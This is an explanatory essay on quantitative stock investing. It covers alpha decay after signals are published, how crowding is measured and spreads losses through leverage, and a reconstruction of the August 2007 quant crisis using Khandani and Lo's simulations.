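If publication attracts copiers, unpublished signals should keep more of their return. Chen and colleagues tested this by having a computer form 29,315 signals from accounting data, dividing one item by another or the change in an item by some earlier figure. For each of about 200 published signals, they picked out the computer-made signals that had also looked statistically strong over the period covered by the original study's data, typically around 6,000. After that period, the published signals kept 53 percent of their original return on average, and the computer-made signals kept 51 percent.

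This is a serious problem for the simple story in which investors read a paper, copy it and compete away the return. But it doesn't follow that the decline was all luck. In another test, Chen and colleagues took the strongest groups of signals in data from 1963 to 1980, when few of the underlying ideas had appeared in journals. Between 1981 and 2004 these signals lost none of their return on average. After 2004 they earned only about 40 percent as much as before. Luck would have worn off in 1981 instead of lasting another 24 years. (These were unusually solid signals, because each group's ranking was an average over 65 versions of the same ratio, which removes much of the luck.)

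Something therefore reduced the returns to both published and unpublished signals in the 2000s. Cheaper trading and the internet are possible causes. Quants were also searching the same accounting databases, so a firm could find these signals without reading about them. In the entry model, new firms' money lowers the return whether they copied the strategy or discovered it themselves, so competition can erode returns even when there is little copying.

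Researchers still dispute the timing of the drop. When Chen and colleagues allow for lower returns after 2004, the drop at the end of the original data disappears, except among signals whose discoverers had explained them as a reward for risk. McLean and Pontiff compare signals within the same month, which also removes changes common to all signals, and they still find a drop. Their data stop in 2013, so they cover much less of the period after 2004.

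### Which signals decay most

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) studied the question in *Why and how systematic strategies decay* by comparing signals with one another. Falck and Rej worked at Capital Fund Management, a quantitative trading firm. The three rebuilt 72 published signals and kept the 60 that had a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3 in the original data. After publication, the typical signal's Sharpe ratio was 55 percent of what it had been.

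If competition causes the decline, returns should fall most for signals that are cheap to trade in large amounts. If overfitting causes it, returns should fall most for signals that have complicated formulas or whose past returns depended on a handful of stocks. Falck and colleagues measured both kinds of trait, using only the original data, to see which ones predicted the later decline.

The best predictor of how much a signal's Sharpe ratio fell was its year of publication, which accounted for 30 percent of the variation between signals. With each later year of publication, signals lost another 5 percentage points of their original Sharpe ratio. This pattern is consistent with both overfitting and crowding. Later researchers may have had fewer real signals left to find, and so searched harder and found more false ones, but later investors also had more money ready to move into a new signal.

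The measures of overfitting accounted for another 15 percent. Signals did worse if their formulas took more than two operations to compute, or if their original performance changed a lot when a few stocks were left out. The measures of how easily investors could trade the signal added almost nothing. When Falck and colleagues looked at company size alone, signals that used larger companies decayed more, as the competition explanation predicts, but company size added little once they accounted for publication year and overfitting.

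This evidence favors overfitting as the explanation, but less strongly than it seems to. The trading measures show how easily money could have moved into a signal, but not how much did. Publication year may also absorb much of the effect of competition, and more than half of the variation between signals remains unexplained.

### Evidence from other countries

Jacobs and Müller, in *Anomalies across the globe* (2020), followed 241 signals in 39 stock markets and found that the United States was the only one where returns reliably fell after publication, even though investors elsewhere can read the same journals just as easily. They suggest that barriers to trading keep markets separate. A firm may need local data, a local broker and permission to short before it can trade on a published signal. The result is also hard to explain by overfitting, because a signal that appeared in American data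 only by chance shouldn't work abroad.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen find in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023) that most published factors can be reproduced and hold up in data from 93 countries. This result also limits the role of luck but does not rule it out, because a factor can pass this test and still earn less than its discoverers reported.

Falck and colleagues also tested their signals in eight foreign markets, where Sharpe ratios averaged only 11 percent of the original American ones. Much of that gap arose because those markets have fewer stocks, which gives a portfolio less chance to spread its risk. Correcting for this raised the figure to 41 percent by one method and 73 percent by another. The study did not compare foreign returns before and after publication, so its figures do not contradict Jacobs and Müller.

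### The reversal rule from 1995 to 2007

Khandani and Lo simulated a one-day strategy of buying yesterday's losers and selling yesterday's winners. Its average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.44 percent in 2000 and 0.13 percent in the first eight months of 2007. The 2007 figure includes the August crisis, but the 2006 return was almost as low, at 0.15 percent. Over the whole period, the return halved about every three and a half years.

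The decline was uneven. The return was 0.45 percent in 2002, no lower than in 2000, then fell to 0.21 percent in 2003 and rose to 0.37 percent in 2004. Even among the smallest tenth of companies, where the rule had worked best, the return had fallen to 0.57 percent by 2007.

Publishing the formula in 1990 was evidently not enough to remove the return. Competition could increase only as trading thousands of stocks a day became cheaper.

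Khandani and Lo list increased competition and the growth of money in such strategies among the causes of the decline. They also list better trading technology, changes in how the market worked and a fall in volatility, but they did not measure how much each cause contributed.

The change in price steps could have had a large effect on the simulated return. In 1995 most exchanges quoted prices in steps of 12.5 cents. The smallest companies' shares cost about $11 on average, so one step was more than 1 percent of the price. If a stock's last trade was at the dealer's buying price one day and at the selling price the next, it would seem to have risen by at least one step, and the simulation would count this as profit from a reversal. American exchanges finished moving to one-cent steps in 2001, which would have lowered the simulated return even if no new firm had started using the rule.

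Many firms borrowed more to make up for the lower returns, which left them more exposed in August 2007.

### How quickly returns fall

Returns on published signals seem to decline over several years. McLean and Pontiff find almost no change in the first 12 months after the original study's data end. Returns then drop by more than 0.20 percentage points a month and stay at about that level until two years after publication. In the third and fourth years they are more than 0.40 points below the average in the original data, and after the fifth year about 0.34 points below. These yearly estimates are rough, and the apparent recovery after the fourth year may be noise.

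Falck and colleagues find a sharper break, beginning about a year and a half before publication. The early start is probably due in part to drafts. In McLean and Pontiff's sample, papers appeared on SSRN, a website where economists post drafts, about a year before journal publication. Falck and colleagues think the fall may be too quick for new money to have caused it, which would be further evidence of overfitting.

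All of these figures are averages over signals from several decades, and newer signals seem to fall further, so a firm cannot use them to predict how long its own strategy will last. A single firm would have trouble even noticing the decline. Suppose a firm knows that its strategy used to have a Sharpe ratio of exactly 1, and the ratio drops to 0.5. The statistical significance of the shortfall grows only with the square root of time, so it takes 16 years to reach two standard deviations. If the ratio drops from 4 to 2, it takes only one year. Firms with fast strategies can therefore learn from their own results that competitors have arrived, while a factor fund may be unable to distinguish decay from bad luck for more than a decade.

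### Why some of the return survives

McLean and Pontiff's signals still earned 0.264 percent a month after publication, or a little over 3 percent a year. Costs explain part of this remaining return, which is measured before they are deducted. In the entry model, new firms stop arriving when the return just covers the cost of running the strategy. Real signals somewhat fit this pattern, since returns after publication were higher for signals that relied on small companies or on stocks that were expensive to trade.

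Returns were also higher when the stocks had large price swings that the rest of their industry did not share. A firm can't hedge these swings by shorting similar companies, so it has a reason to keep each position small. McLean and Pontiff found that these swings mattered more than any of the trading costs they measured.

Another possibility is that the remaining return is payment for risk. Investors may avoid a strategy that does badly in recessions, for example, even when they know that it pays well on average. In that case the return should survive publication. But when Chen and colleagues sorted signals by their discoverers' explanations, returns fell by 71 percent for the 36 signals attributed to risk, compared with 42 percent for the rest. The difference is only marginally significant, but if the returns on those 36 signals were payment for risk, they should have fallen less.

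Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, suggest that investors do not know how much money to put into a new signal. The usual measure of alpha assumes that they split their money between the signal and the stock market in the way that turned out best in hindsight. Across 177 published signals, alpha after publication was clearly positive by this measure, but the average was close to zero when Gonçalves and colleagues used the split that an investor could have worked out from earlier data.

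For example, suppose the stock market has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, and a signal's Sharpe ratio falls from 0.8 before publication to 0.2 afterwards. Their returns are equally volatile and uncorrelated. An investor relying on the old record would put twice as much into the signal as into the market and end up with a Sharpe ratio of 0.36, which is lower than the 0.40 from holding only the market. Putting half as much into the signal as into the market would have given a ratio of 0.45, so the signal was still worth holding, but in a smaller amount.

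Gonçalves and colleagues got much the same result when they let investors allow for the usual drop in return, presumably because some signals fall much further than others. An investor can do better by combining many signals and trusting each one less than its past record would justify, which is roughly what quants do. This explains why few investors would trade a single published signal. In the model used by Gonçalves and colleagues, quants leave some of the return behind because the caution that makes them profitable also stops them from trading enough to remove it all.

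### Published signals and secret ones

Most of this evidence comes from signals published in academic journals, which differ from the ones that trading firms keep private. Private signals usually spread to one firm at a time, for instance when an employee leaves, rather than becoming available to everyone in the same month as a journal article does. Falck and colleagues therefore think competition is less of a worry for private ideas that leak slowly. Many published signals also use annual accounts and give small companies as much weight as large ones. A firm that trades every few minutes has less capacity, so a single rival could harm it much more.

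It is unclear whether trading firms' private signals are more overfitted than published ones. A firm loses its own money when it trusts a lucky result, so it has a stronger reason than a journal to test carefully. But it may test millions of formulas, which gives it more lucky results to reject. A firm with an excellent signal has little reason to publish it, so fewer of the best signals may appear in journals.

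A secret strategy's return can also fall even if nobody leaks the strategy. The return falls as the owner invests more, and in the entry model a single firm with no competitors lowers it from 10 percent to 5 percent. Other firms may also find the same signal independently, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest they could have done with accounting data.

When a secret leaks to a firm that is ready to use it, the original firm's profit can in principle fall suddenly. In the entry model, one equal rival cuts that profit from $250 million to $111 million, or by 56 percent. Jane Street alleged a similar fall, but an equal rival would have earned as much as the original firm, and the defendants said they had made very little.

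## Crowding: how separate firms come to hold the same positions

A strategy is crowded when many firms hold similar positions, so that one firm's trades affect the others' results. Crowding makes these firms lose money at the same time, whereas alpha decay lowers what a strategy earns on average.

Suppose an investor divides money equally among ten funds, each with a yearly standard deviation of 10 percent. The whole investment has a standard deviation of about 3.2 percent if the funds' results are unrelated, but 10 percent if all ten hold the same stocks. The average return is the same in both cases, and nobody could tell them apart from one fund's record.

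*Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (Volpati, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways in which crowding hurts a strategy's users. The first is alpha decay, which happens because users compete for the same return. The other two are separate effects. Users raise one another's trading costs by sending similar orders at the same time, and one fund's sales can force others to sell.

Volpati and colleagues also note that crowding is a slightly paradoxical idea, because every purchase is somebody else's sale. But the sellers may be thousands of people with unrelated reasons to sell, while the quants who bought from them follow similar rules and borrow from similar lenders. The quants may therefore all want to sell on the same day.

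Firms can end up in the same positions by copying each other, searching the same data or using the same vendor's risk model. It is less obvious why they keep adding money after the trade has reached capacity.

### Trading without seeing the crowd

Stein (2009), in *Presidential Address*, doubts that markets always become more efficient as professionals replace amateurs. One of his reasons is that a firm often cannot know how many others are entering the same trade. This happens with strategies he calls "unanchored", which give no estimate of what a stock is worth.

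In the earlier example of alpha decay, the predicted price of $101 anchors the trade, because a firm that arrives when the price is $100.80 can see that little profit is left. Momentum strategies, which buy recent winners and short recent losers, have no such anchor. If other momentum firms push up a winner's price, the signal to buy it gets stronger.

*Crowding and Tail Risk in Momentum Returns* (Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke, 2020) turns Stein's argument into a model with three groups of investors. Informed investors know how much a piece of news is worth. Momentum investors try to infer it from the price. A third group doesn't believe there is any news and trades against the price move. In a simple version, the price moves by the capital-weighted average of what the groups believe the news is worth.

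Suppose the news is worth 9 percent and each group has a third of the capital. The price rises by 6 percent, because two of the groups value the news at 9 percent and the third values it at zero. Momentum investors know that prices usually rise by two-thirds of what the news is worth. They see the 6 percent rise, correctly infer that the news is worth 9 percent, and earn the remaining 3 percent when everyone learns the news.

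Now suppose that momentum investors have half the capital, informed investors still have a third, and nobody knows that the momentum group has grown. Momentum investors still multiply the price rise by one and a half to estimate the value of the news. Their buying raises the price, which raises their estimate, which makes them buy more. The price settles only after rising 12 percent. They then think the news is worth 18 percent and expect to earn another 6, but they lose 3 percent when the news comes out.

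In symbols, let $\delta$ be the value of the news, $f$ the price rise, and $k_I$ and $k_M$ the shares of capital held by informed and momentum investors. Let $\lambda$ be the combined share that momentum investors assume the two groups have, which is two-thirds here. Then

$$f = k_I\,\delta + k_M\,\frac{f}{\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\frac{\lambda\,k_I\,\delta}{\lambda-k_M}$$

As $k_M$ approaches two-thirds, the price rise grows without limit. At 60 percent, news worth 9 percent moves the price by 30 percent.

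This overshoot happens because momentum investors don't know how large the crowd is. If they knew that they had half the capital, they would estimate the news correctly and the price would rise by 7.5 percent. They would each earn less than before, which is ordinary alpha decay, but there would be no crash. However, in the model in *Comomentum* (Lou and Polk, 2022), momentum trading destabilizes prices even when traders know how much momentum capital there is, because they don't reduce their trading enough to offset the growth in that capital.

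Barroso and colleagues also object that the investors in this example are too naive. They treat a 30 percent rise like a 3 percent rise, only ten times larger. A careful investor would suspect that other momentum investors had caused such a large rise, and would buy less. When Barroso and colleagues make their investors this cautious, the model no longer produces crashes. Stein's argument therefore depends on firms that don't know the size of the crowd and don't allow for that ignorance.

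### How one firm's loss spreads to another

Stein's other reason is leverage. A firm decides how much to borrow by weighing the extra profit against the risk to itself. If it later has to sell quickly, it also lowers the prices of stocks that other firms hold, but it has no reason to consider their losses when it borrows.

How much damage the sale does depends on price impact. Traders often estimate this with a square-root rule:

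$$\text{impact} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the stock's daily volatility, $Q$ is the number of shares sold and $V$ is the number that normally trade in a day. The rule also has a multiplying constant, which is close to one. If a stock's daily volatility is 2 percent, selling a tenth of a day's volume lowers the price by about 0.6 percent, a full day's volume by about 2 percent, and ten days' volume by about 6.3 percent. The last figure is an extrapolation, since most of the evidence for the rule comes from much smaller orders that firms traded patiently, and a forced sale could lower the price further.

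*Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) studied large orders by American institutions and found that prices respond mainly to the orders' combined net flow, regardless of which institution placed each one. If ten firms each hold one day's volume of a stock, a firm that considers only its own position will expect its sale to lower the price by 2 percent. If all ten sell together, the price falls by 6.3 percent.

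Suppose funds A and B hold the same market-neutral portfolio of small-company stocks. Each has $100 million of capital, $400 million of long positions and $400 million of short positions, so its leverage is 8 to 1, the most its lenders allow. About $320 million of the stocks on each side changes hands on a normal day, and each stock has a daily volatility of 2 percent.

Fund A loses $20 million on an unrelated bet in bonds. It now has $80 million of capital, which supports only $640 million of positions, so it must sell $80 million of its long positions and buy back $80 million of its shorts. That is a quarter of a day's volume on each side. By the square-root rule, the long stocks fall by 1 percent and the shorted stocks rise by 1 percent.

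Fund B had no position in the bonds, but it loses 1 percent on $800 million of positions, or $8 million, which is 8 percent of its capital. Its leverage rises to 8.7, so it must cut $64 million of positions. Fund A has lost another $6.4 million on the positions it kept and must sell again. Each round of sales lowers both funds' capital and can cause another round.

*Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019) points out that an institution can come under pressure this way from others that it didn't know held the same assets. Being market-neutral doesn't protect B, because A's sales push the long stocks down and its purchases push the shorted stocks up. B loses on both sides, even though the market as a whole may hardly move.

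If A had used leverage of 4 to 1, it would have had to sell only half as much after the same $20 million loss. The price impact would have been about 0.7 percent, and B would have lost $5.7 million instead of $8 million. A's lower leverage would have saved B $2.3 million without earning A anything. If B had also used leverage of 4 to 1, it would have lost only $2.8 million. Halving everyone's leverage reduces B's loss by almost two-thirds, because B has fewer positions to lose money on and each position loses less.

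Prices may recover once the forced sales end, since nothing has happened to the companies themselves. B recovers its losses only on the positions it still holds. Its survival depends on its leverage, its lenders and how much its portfolio overlaps with A's. The quality of its signal does not affect the initial loss, so the firms that fail after such losses do not necessarily have the worst strategies.

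### Measuring a crowd

No outsider can see every quant's positions, so researchers look for traces of crowding in prices, in public filings and in orders.

Lou and Polk look for crowding in prices, because firms that trade momentum buy or sell many of the same stocks together, which should make those stocks move together. At the end of each month, they ranked American stocks by their returns over the past year, leaving out the latest month, and took the top and bottom tenths. They removed the part of each stock's weekly return that came from its industry, the overall market, company size or cheapness. They then measured the correlation between each stock's remaining return and that of the rest of its group, and called the average correlation comomentum. Between 1965 and 2011, comomentum averaged 0.092 and ranged from 0.037 to 0.241.

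After the months in the lowest fifth for comomentum, a momentum strategy earned an average of 0.88 percent a month over the next year. After those in the highest fifth, it lost an average of 0.18 percent a month in the first year and 0.84 percent a month in the second. In the first six months, the strategy lost more than 5 percent in 10.4 percent of weeks after high comomentum, compared with 2.1 percent after low comomentum.

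Comomentum's main weakness is that stocks may move together for reasons unrelated to quants. It rose in 2008, for instance, when investors were selling bank shares after bad news about banks. Lou and Polk count this as momentum trading because their definition includes anyone who trades like a momentum investor. That definition is reasonable for studying prices, but it makes comomentum a poor measure of the number of quantitative firms. Even so, their results are hard to dismiss as coincidence. Comomentum did not predict momentum returns between 1927 and 1964, when institutions owned few stocks, and after 1980 it predicted them better among stocks with more institutional owners.

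Lou and Polk also tested value investing, which should be anchored because buying cheap stocks makes them less cheap and weakens the signal. Stein's argument implies that such a trade should be less likely to overshoot. The value strategy earned higher returns after periods when value stocks moved together unusually closely. Over the following two years, its returns were about 1.2 percent a month higher after the fifth of periods with the strongest co-movement than after the fifth with the weakest. Strong correlation among a strategy's stocks is therefore not always a reason to leave it.

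Brown, Howard and Lundblad (2022), in *Crowded Trades and Tail Risk*, measure crowding using hedge funds' reported holdings. One of their measures divides the dollar value of the funds' holdings in a stock by the stock's average daily trading volume, which gives the number of days the funds would need to sell those holdings if they made up all the trading. Chincarini, Lazo Paz and Moneta (2023) use the same measure and compare it to the time needed to empty a crowded room, which depends on both the number of people and the size of the exit.

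*Study finds ‘significant’ crowding in hedge funds* describes data on the American holdings of 1,466 hedge fund managers from 2004 to 2016. The average exit time rose from about 18 days to 26 over that period, as Swedroe reports in *Crowded Trades & Tail Risk*. The most crowded stocks had the highest returns, the opposite of what alpha decay would suggest. But Lundblad, Howard and Brown found that stocks with more exposure to crowding fell further when markets were in distress, which helped explain why some hedge funds had especially large losses. The higher average return may compensate investors for that risk. Hedge funds may also be good at picking stocks, or their buying may still have been pushing prices up.

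The filings list long positions but leave out shorts and borrowing. Fund B's filing would therefore show $400 million of stocks but leave out its other $400 million of positions and the leverage that made A's sales so harmful to it. Managers also file only once a quarter, so the method cannot detect crowding among firms that hold positions for only a few days. Many of the funds in the data pick stocks by judgement, and quants may behave differently.

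Volpati and colleagues, several of whom worked at Capital Fund Management, looked at orders instead. They calculated which stocks a momentum investor would need to buy or sell each day, assuming the investor traded slowly to reduce costs. They compared these trades with the daily balance of buying and selling in about 1,600 American stocks from 2011 to 2018. A second dataset contained institutions' orders from 1999 to 2014, which made up about a tenth of the market's volume.

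The correlation between the expected momentum trades and the actual orders was only about 1 percent in size, but much too large to be chance. In the market-wide data it was negative, with more selling in stocks that momentum investors should have been buying. Volpati and colleagues explain this by how the investors trade. A patient buyer posts a price and waits for a seller to accept it, and the trade counts as a sale in the data because the seller acted last. The correlation was positive in the institutional data, which record who was actually buying.

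The market-wide correlation grew stronger after 2012, so momentum trading seems to have become more crowded. Volpati and colleagues also estimated that the trading costs of a standard momentum strategy had risen to about the size of its profit. They assumed for this estimate that price impact rises in proportion to order size, although they say they would expect it to rise with the square root of order size. They found other versions of momentum that were less crowded and still profitable. Their results for value and company size were too noisy to show a trend.

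This method comes closest to observing the crowd as it trades, but it requires data that few outsiders have. It also measures only trading, so it would miss a large group of firms that hold the same stocks but are not trading them. Volpati and colleagues did not test whether their measure predicts later returns or crashes.

Firms can buy some of these measures from vendors. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) describes a crowding score that includes a correlation measure similar to Lou and Polk's, calculated over the past 63 trading days.

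### Whether crowding predicts crashes

Barroso and colleagues used institutional holdings to build another measure of crowding, based on how strongly institutions had been buying past winners and selling past losers. The studies' findings differ most on large losses.

| Study | Evidence of crowding | Average return after crowding | Large losses after crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and Polk | Correlated returns of momentum stocks | Lower | More common |
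| Brown and colleagues | Holdings relative to trading volume | Higher | Deeper in market distress |
| Volpati and colleagues | Orders that match momentum trades | Not tested | Not tested |
| Barroso and colleagues | Institutions' momentum trading | Lower | Generally no more common |

Lou and Polk found that momentum earns less after it becomes crowded, and so did Barroso and colleagues. But when their measure of crowding was high, momentum returns were usually less volatile and less prone to crashes. Barroso and colleagues also found that institutions reduced their momentum trading when the danger of feedback was high, as the cautious investors in their model do.

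Part of the disagreement may come from using returns to measure crowding. Stocks could start to move together because the market has become dangerous, and their correlation would then predict crashes even without a crowd. Barroso and colleagues found some support for this using a different return-based measure, the gap in returns between past winners and past losers. After they removed the part of the gap related to institutional crowding, the rest predicted crashes as well as the full gap had. However, their own measure of crowding depends on holdings reports, which omit leverage.

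*Not All Factors Crowd Equally* (2025), a preprint that covers several factors, also finds fewer crashes in crowded momentum. Between 2001 and 2024, crowded momentum was 0.38 times as likely as usual to have a return in its worst tenth, while crowded reversal factors were 1.7 to 1.8 times as likely as usual. Choosing factors by how crowded they were gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.22, compared with 0.39 for choosing factors that had recently done well. On this evidence, crowding measures are more useful for deciding how much to borrow than what to buy.

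Crowding may be dangerous only when something forces firms to sell. In the two-fund example, overlapping with A costs B nothing until A loses money on bonds. Barroso and colleagues likewise reject crowding as a sufficient cause of momentum crashes, but they did not test what happens when lenders withdraw money from a crowded trade. Brown and colleagues found that crowded stocks fall further in market distress, which fits this view.

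### Firms that offset one another's trades

DeMiguel, Martin-Utrera and Uppal (2022) argue in *Can Competition Increase Profits in Factor Investing?* that quantitative firms using different signals can lower one another's trading costs, so more firms do not always mean higher costs for each. One firm may be buying a stock because it is cheap while another is selling it because its price has fallen. Much of their trading then cancels out, as it does when a single firm combines its own signals before sending an order.

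A second firm can reduce the price impact that the first firm faces, even if their trades are unrelated, so that they trade in the same direction as often as in opposite directions. Suppose each firm trades one day's volume of a stock with a daily volatility of 2 percent. Trading alone, a firm moves the price against itself by 2 percent. If both firms use the same signal, they always trade in the same direction and move the price by 2.8 percent. If their signals are unrelated, they move the price by 2.8 percent half the time and by about zero the other half. The average is 1.4 percent, so each firm does better than it would alone.

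The benefit in this example comes from the square-root rule. If impact rose in proportion to the amount traded, the average for unrelated signals would be 2 percent, the same as trading alone.

An earlier version of the work, *What Alleviates Crowding in Factor Investing?*, estimates that this effect raises the capacity of factor strategies by 45 percent, the best amount to invest by 43 percent and profits by 22 percent. In the later version, DeMiguel and colleagues use 18 factors and mutual fund holdings, and find that competition within one factor still reduces its profits, while competition in other factors can increase them. A new firm therefore reduces its rivals' profits if it copies their signal, but may increase them if it trades on a different one.

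The trades cancel out only if they happen at about the same time and come from firms that are adjusting their positions normally. If several firms have to close all their positions at once, a firm that holds a stock because it is cheap and another that holds it because it has recently risen will both be selling it.

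## The quant crisis of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative stock funds reported record losses. On Tuesday and Wednesday, when the heavy losses began, other kinds of hedge fund reported nothing unusual. On Friday prices moved most of the way back. The funds kept their trading records private, so outsiders have had to reconstruct the week from market prices, press reports and letters to investors.

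### Leverage before the crisis

As the return on the one-day reversal rule fell, a fund could still give its investors what they were used to by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo calculated how much leverage this would have taken, starting from 2 to 1 in 1998:

$$\text{leverage needed in year } t = 2\times\frac{\text{average return in 1998}}{\text{average return in year } t}$$

| Year | Average daily return at 2 to 1 | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
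|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.00 |
| 1999 | 0.44% | 2.57 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.56 |
| 2001 | 0.31% | 3.63 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.52 |
| 2003 | 0.21% | 5.53 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.04 |
| 2005 | 0.26% | 4.40 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.76 |
| 2007 | 0.13% | 8.96 |

(The last column uses unrounded returns.) These figures are what a fund would have needed, and few outsiders know how much funds actually borrowed. In a second paper on the crisis, from 2008, Khandani and Lo, who had no access to lenders' records, describe leverage between 4 to 1 and 10 to 1 as quite common among market-neutral quants, with the fastest traders at the upper end.

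Borrowing restored the return but added risk. In 1998 the rule's daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.84 percent. By 2006 it had fallen to 0.52 percent without leverage, but leverage of 8 to 1 raised it to 2.08 percent. A fund that had borrowed enough to keep its 1998 return was taking about two and a half times its 1998 risk.

The quants may have helped create the low volatility that made their borrowing look safe. A strategy that buys falling stocks and sells rising ones dampens price swings, and Khandani and Lo suggest that the growth of such strategies was one reason volatility had declined. If so, volatility would rise again once the funds stopped trading.

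The average stock hedge fund in Khandani and Lo's database had also grown, from $62 million in assets in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007. Together, these funds managed more than $160 billion at the start of 2007, a record.

That summer, the American mortgage market was in trouble. Two Bear Stearns funds that invested in credit collapsed in June. In July another hedge fund firm, Sowood Capital, lost more than half its value and sold its portfolio to a rival, Citadel. Quant firms that traded only stocks were not directly exposed to these losses. But some hedge funds and bank trading desks held both mortgage investments and market-neutral stock portfolios, and the stocks were much easier to sell.

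### The week of August 6

The table shows how the one-day rule would have performed that week, before trading costs, next to the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The last column follows a fund that starts with $100 million of capital and keeps $400 million invested on each side every day. (The rule picks new stocks daily, so the fund keeps the same amount invested but not the same stocks.)

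| Day | Return at 2 to 1 | Return at 8 to 1 | S&P 500 | Capital at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, August 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% | $102.0 million |
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% | $97.4 million |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% | $86.0 million |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% | $74.6 million |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% | $98.3 million |

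Khandani and Lo call the returns in the first column "unleveraged", although leverage is already 2 to 1. At 8 to 1, every position is four times as large, and so is every gain or loss.

Without extra leverage, the rule lost 6.85 percent from Tuesday to Thursday. Based on its 2006 volatility, the standard deviation of its three-day return should have been about 0.9 percent, so this loss was 7.6 standard deviations. Friday's gain was 11.4 daily standard deviations. The weekly result alone would not have revealed these swings, because the loss for the whole week at 8 to 1 leverage was 1.72 percent, which was not unusual.

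The S&P 500 and an index of stock markets in other developed countries both rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, when the quants began losing heavily. The wider American market did not fall sharply until Thursday.

Khandani and Lo also ran the rule separately in ten groups of companies sorted by size. From Tuesday to Thursday, it lost 9.33 percent in the fourth-smallest group and 3.46 percent among the largest companies, but it gained 2.54 percent among the smallest. This fits what a big quant fund would probably have owned, because the rule offered almost no profit among the largest companies and the smallest were too hard to trade in bulk.

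### Losses at real funds

Khandani and Lo collected these losses from press reports at the time:

| Fund | Reported loss | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs Global Equity Opportunities | More than 30% | Week of August 6 |
| Tykhe Capital's largest hedge fund | About 20% | August, as reported on the 10th |
| Highbridge Statistical Opportunities | 18% | As of August 8 |
| A key Renaissance fund | 8.7% | August, as reported on the 10th |
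| Highbridge Statistical Market Neutral | 5.2% | August 1 to 8 |

Most of these figures stop before Friday's rebound, so they don't show how the funds finished the month. AQR Capital Management, Barclays Global Investors and D. E. Shaw also disclosed significant losses, according to *Billion-dollar losses as quant funds battle volatility surge*.

Global Alpha, a larger Goldman fund, lost 22.5 percent in August, its worst month ever, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by global1invest as *Goldman Sachs Group Inc.'s Global Alpha hedge fund fell 22.5 percent* (2007). The fund lost money on currencies as well as stocks, so crowding among stock funds can explain only part of the loss.

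The funds that made headlines were the ones that did worst. Khandani and Lo report that an index of market-neutral stock funds lost only 0.39 percent over the whole of August. Some funds presumably recovered after August 9, and others may never have held the crowded stocks.

### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo proposed that somebody had closed one or more very large market-neutral portfolios in a hurry. They called this the unwind hypothesis.

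They suspected that the seller was a fund with many strategies or a bank's own trading desk. A firm with losses on mortgage investments might have sold its stocks to meet a margin call, a lender's demand for more cash or collateral. The timing is plausible because firms usually take several business days after the end of a month to value their holdings, so some may have learned the full size of their July losses around August 7.

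The rise in the stock indexes is also consistent with a firm closing a market-neutral portfolio, which it can do without moving the market as a whole. Selling an ordinary portfolio of shares would have pushed the indexes down.

In Khandani and Lo's account, the funds that lost money on Tuesday and Wednesday then cut their positions, either by choice or because they had reached their lenders' limits. These cuts caused more losses on Thursday. Khandani and Lo think that funds with mostly long positions joined in, which would help explain that day's fall in the S&P 500. But Thursday also brought news that the French bank BNP Paribas had suspended withdrawals from three mortgage-related funds, so the index might have fallen without any selling by quants.

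Friday's rebound is strong evidence that the price changes were temporary. Such a quick return would be hard to explain if traders had learned something bad about the companies, or if the strategies had permanently stopped working. Prices would return if the forced selling had ended, or if new investors had noticed that some stocks had become oddly cheap and others oddly expensive. The rebound does not show who sold first or whether that seller had a choice.

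Khandani and Lo use a deliberately useless strategy to show why the losses are weak evidence about the quality of a signal. In their example, several large funds buy American stocks with odd CUSIPs, or identification numbers, and short those with even ones. If one fund has to close its positions quickly, they all lose money, even though the numbers don't predict returns. Funds with an excellent signal would lose money in the same way.

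The same simulation for 1998 suggests that the danger was fairly new. The reversal rule made 0.96 percent on August 17 that year, when Russia defaulted on its debt, and 1.04 percent on August 21, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost $550 million. It lost 1.62 percent on August 31 but made 6.59 percent the next day. Khandani and Lo think three things may each partly explain the difference: in 1998 fewer firms traded both bonds and market-neutral stock portfolios, those portfolios were smaller, and they used less leverage.

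### Evidence from individual trades

For their second paper, Khandani and Lo used records of about 805 million trades in 1,500 American stocks between July and September 2007. They had prices for every five minutes, so they could look for the time of day when the selling started.

They simulated five factor portfolios. Three were value portfolios, which bought stocks that were cheap relative to the company's book value, earnings or cash flow, and shorted expensive ones. The other two bet on momentum, one in stock prices and the other in earnings. The value portfolios had been losing money since the beginning of July, while the momentum portfolios had been gaining.

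Khandani and Lo also examined trading volume, because a slow decline in cheap stocks might only mean that investors had stopped liking them. If funds were closing factor portfolios, the stocks that these factors ranked highest and lowest should have traded more heavily than those in the middle. Before July, the rankings had never explained as much as 5 percent of the differences in trading activity between stocks. They explained more than 10 percent in early August, and the figure was still above 5 percent in the autumn. Khandani and Lo concluded that funds had begun closing positions in July and continued for months after the crisis.

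They also identified two bursts of selling. The first was on Wednesday, August 1, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. Portfolios based on book value and earnings fell while the other three rose slightly, so the seller had probably been betting on cheap stocks. The second ran from the market open on Monday, August 6, until about 1 p.m. It was strongest in financial companies, and the seller seemed to own stocks that were cheap relative to book value and to be short those with strong earnings momentum. The first paper had dated the losses from Tuesday because the rule still showed a gain at Monday's close.

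The factors did not all lose money on the same days. With leverage of 8 to 1, a fund using the book-value portfolio would have lost 24 percent between the morning of August 1 and the close on August 7. A fund using the price-momentum portfolio with the same leverage would have lost about 31 percent on August 8 and 9 alone.

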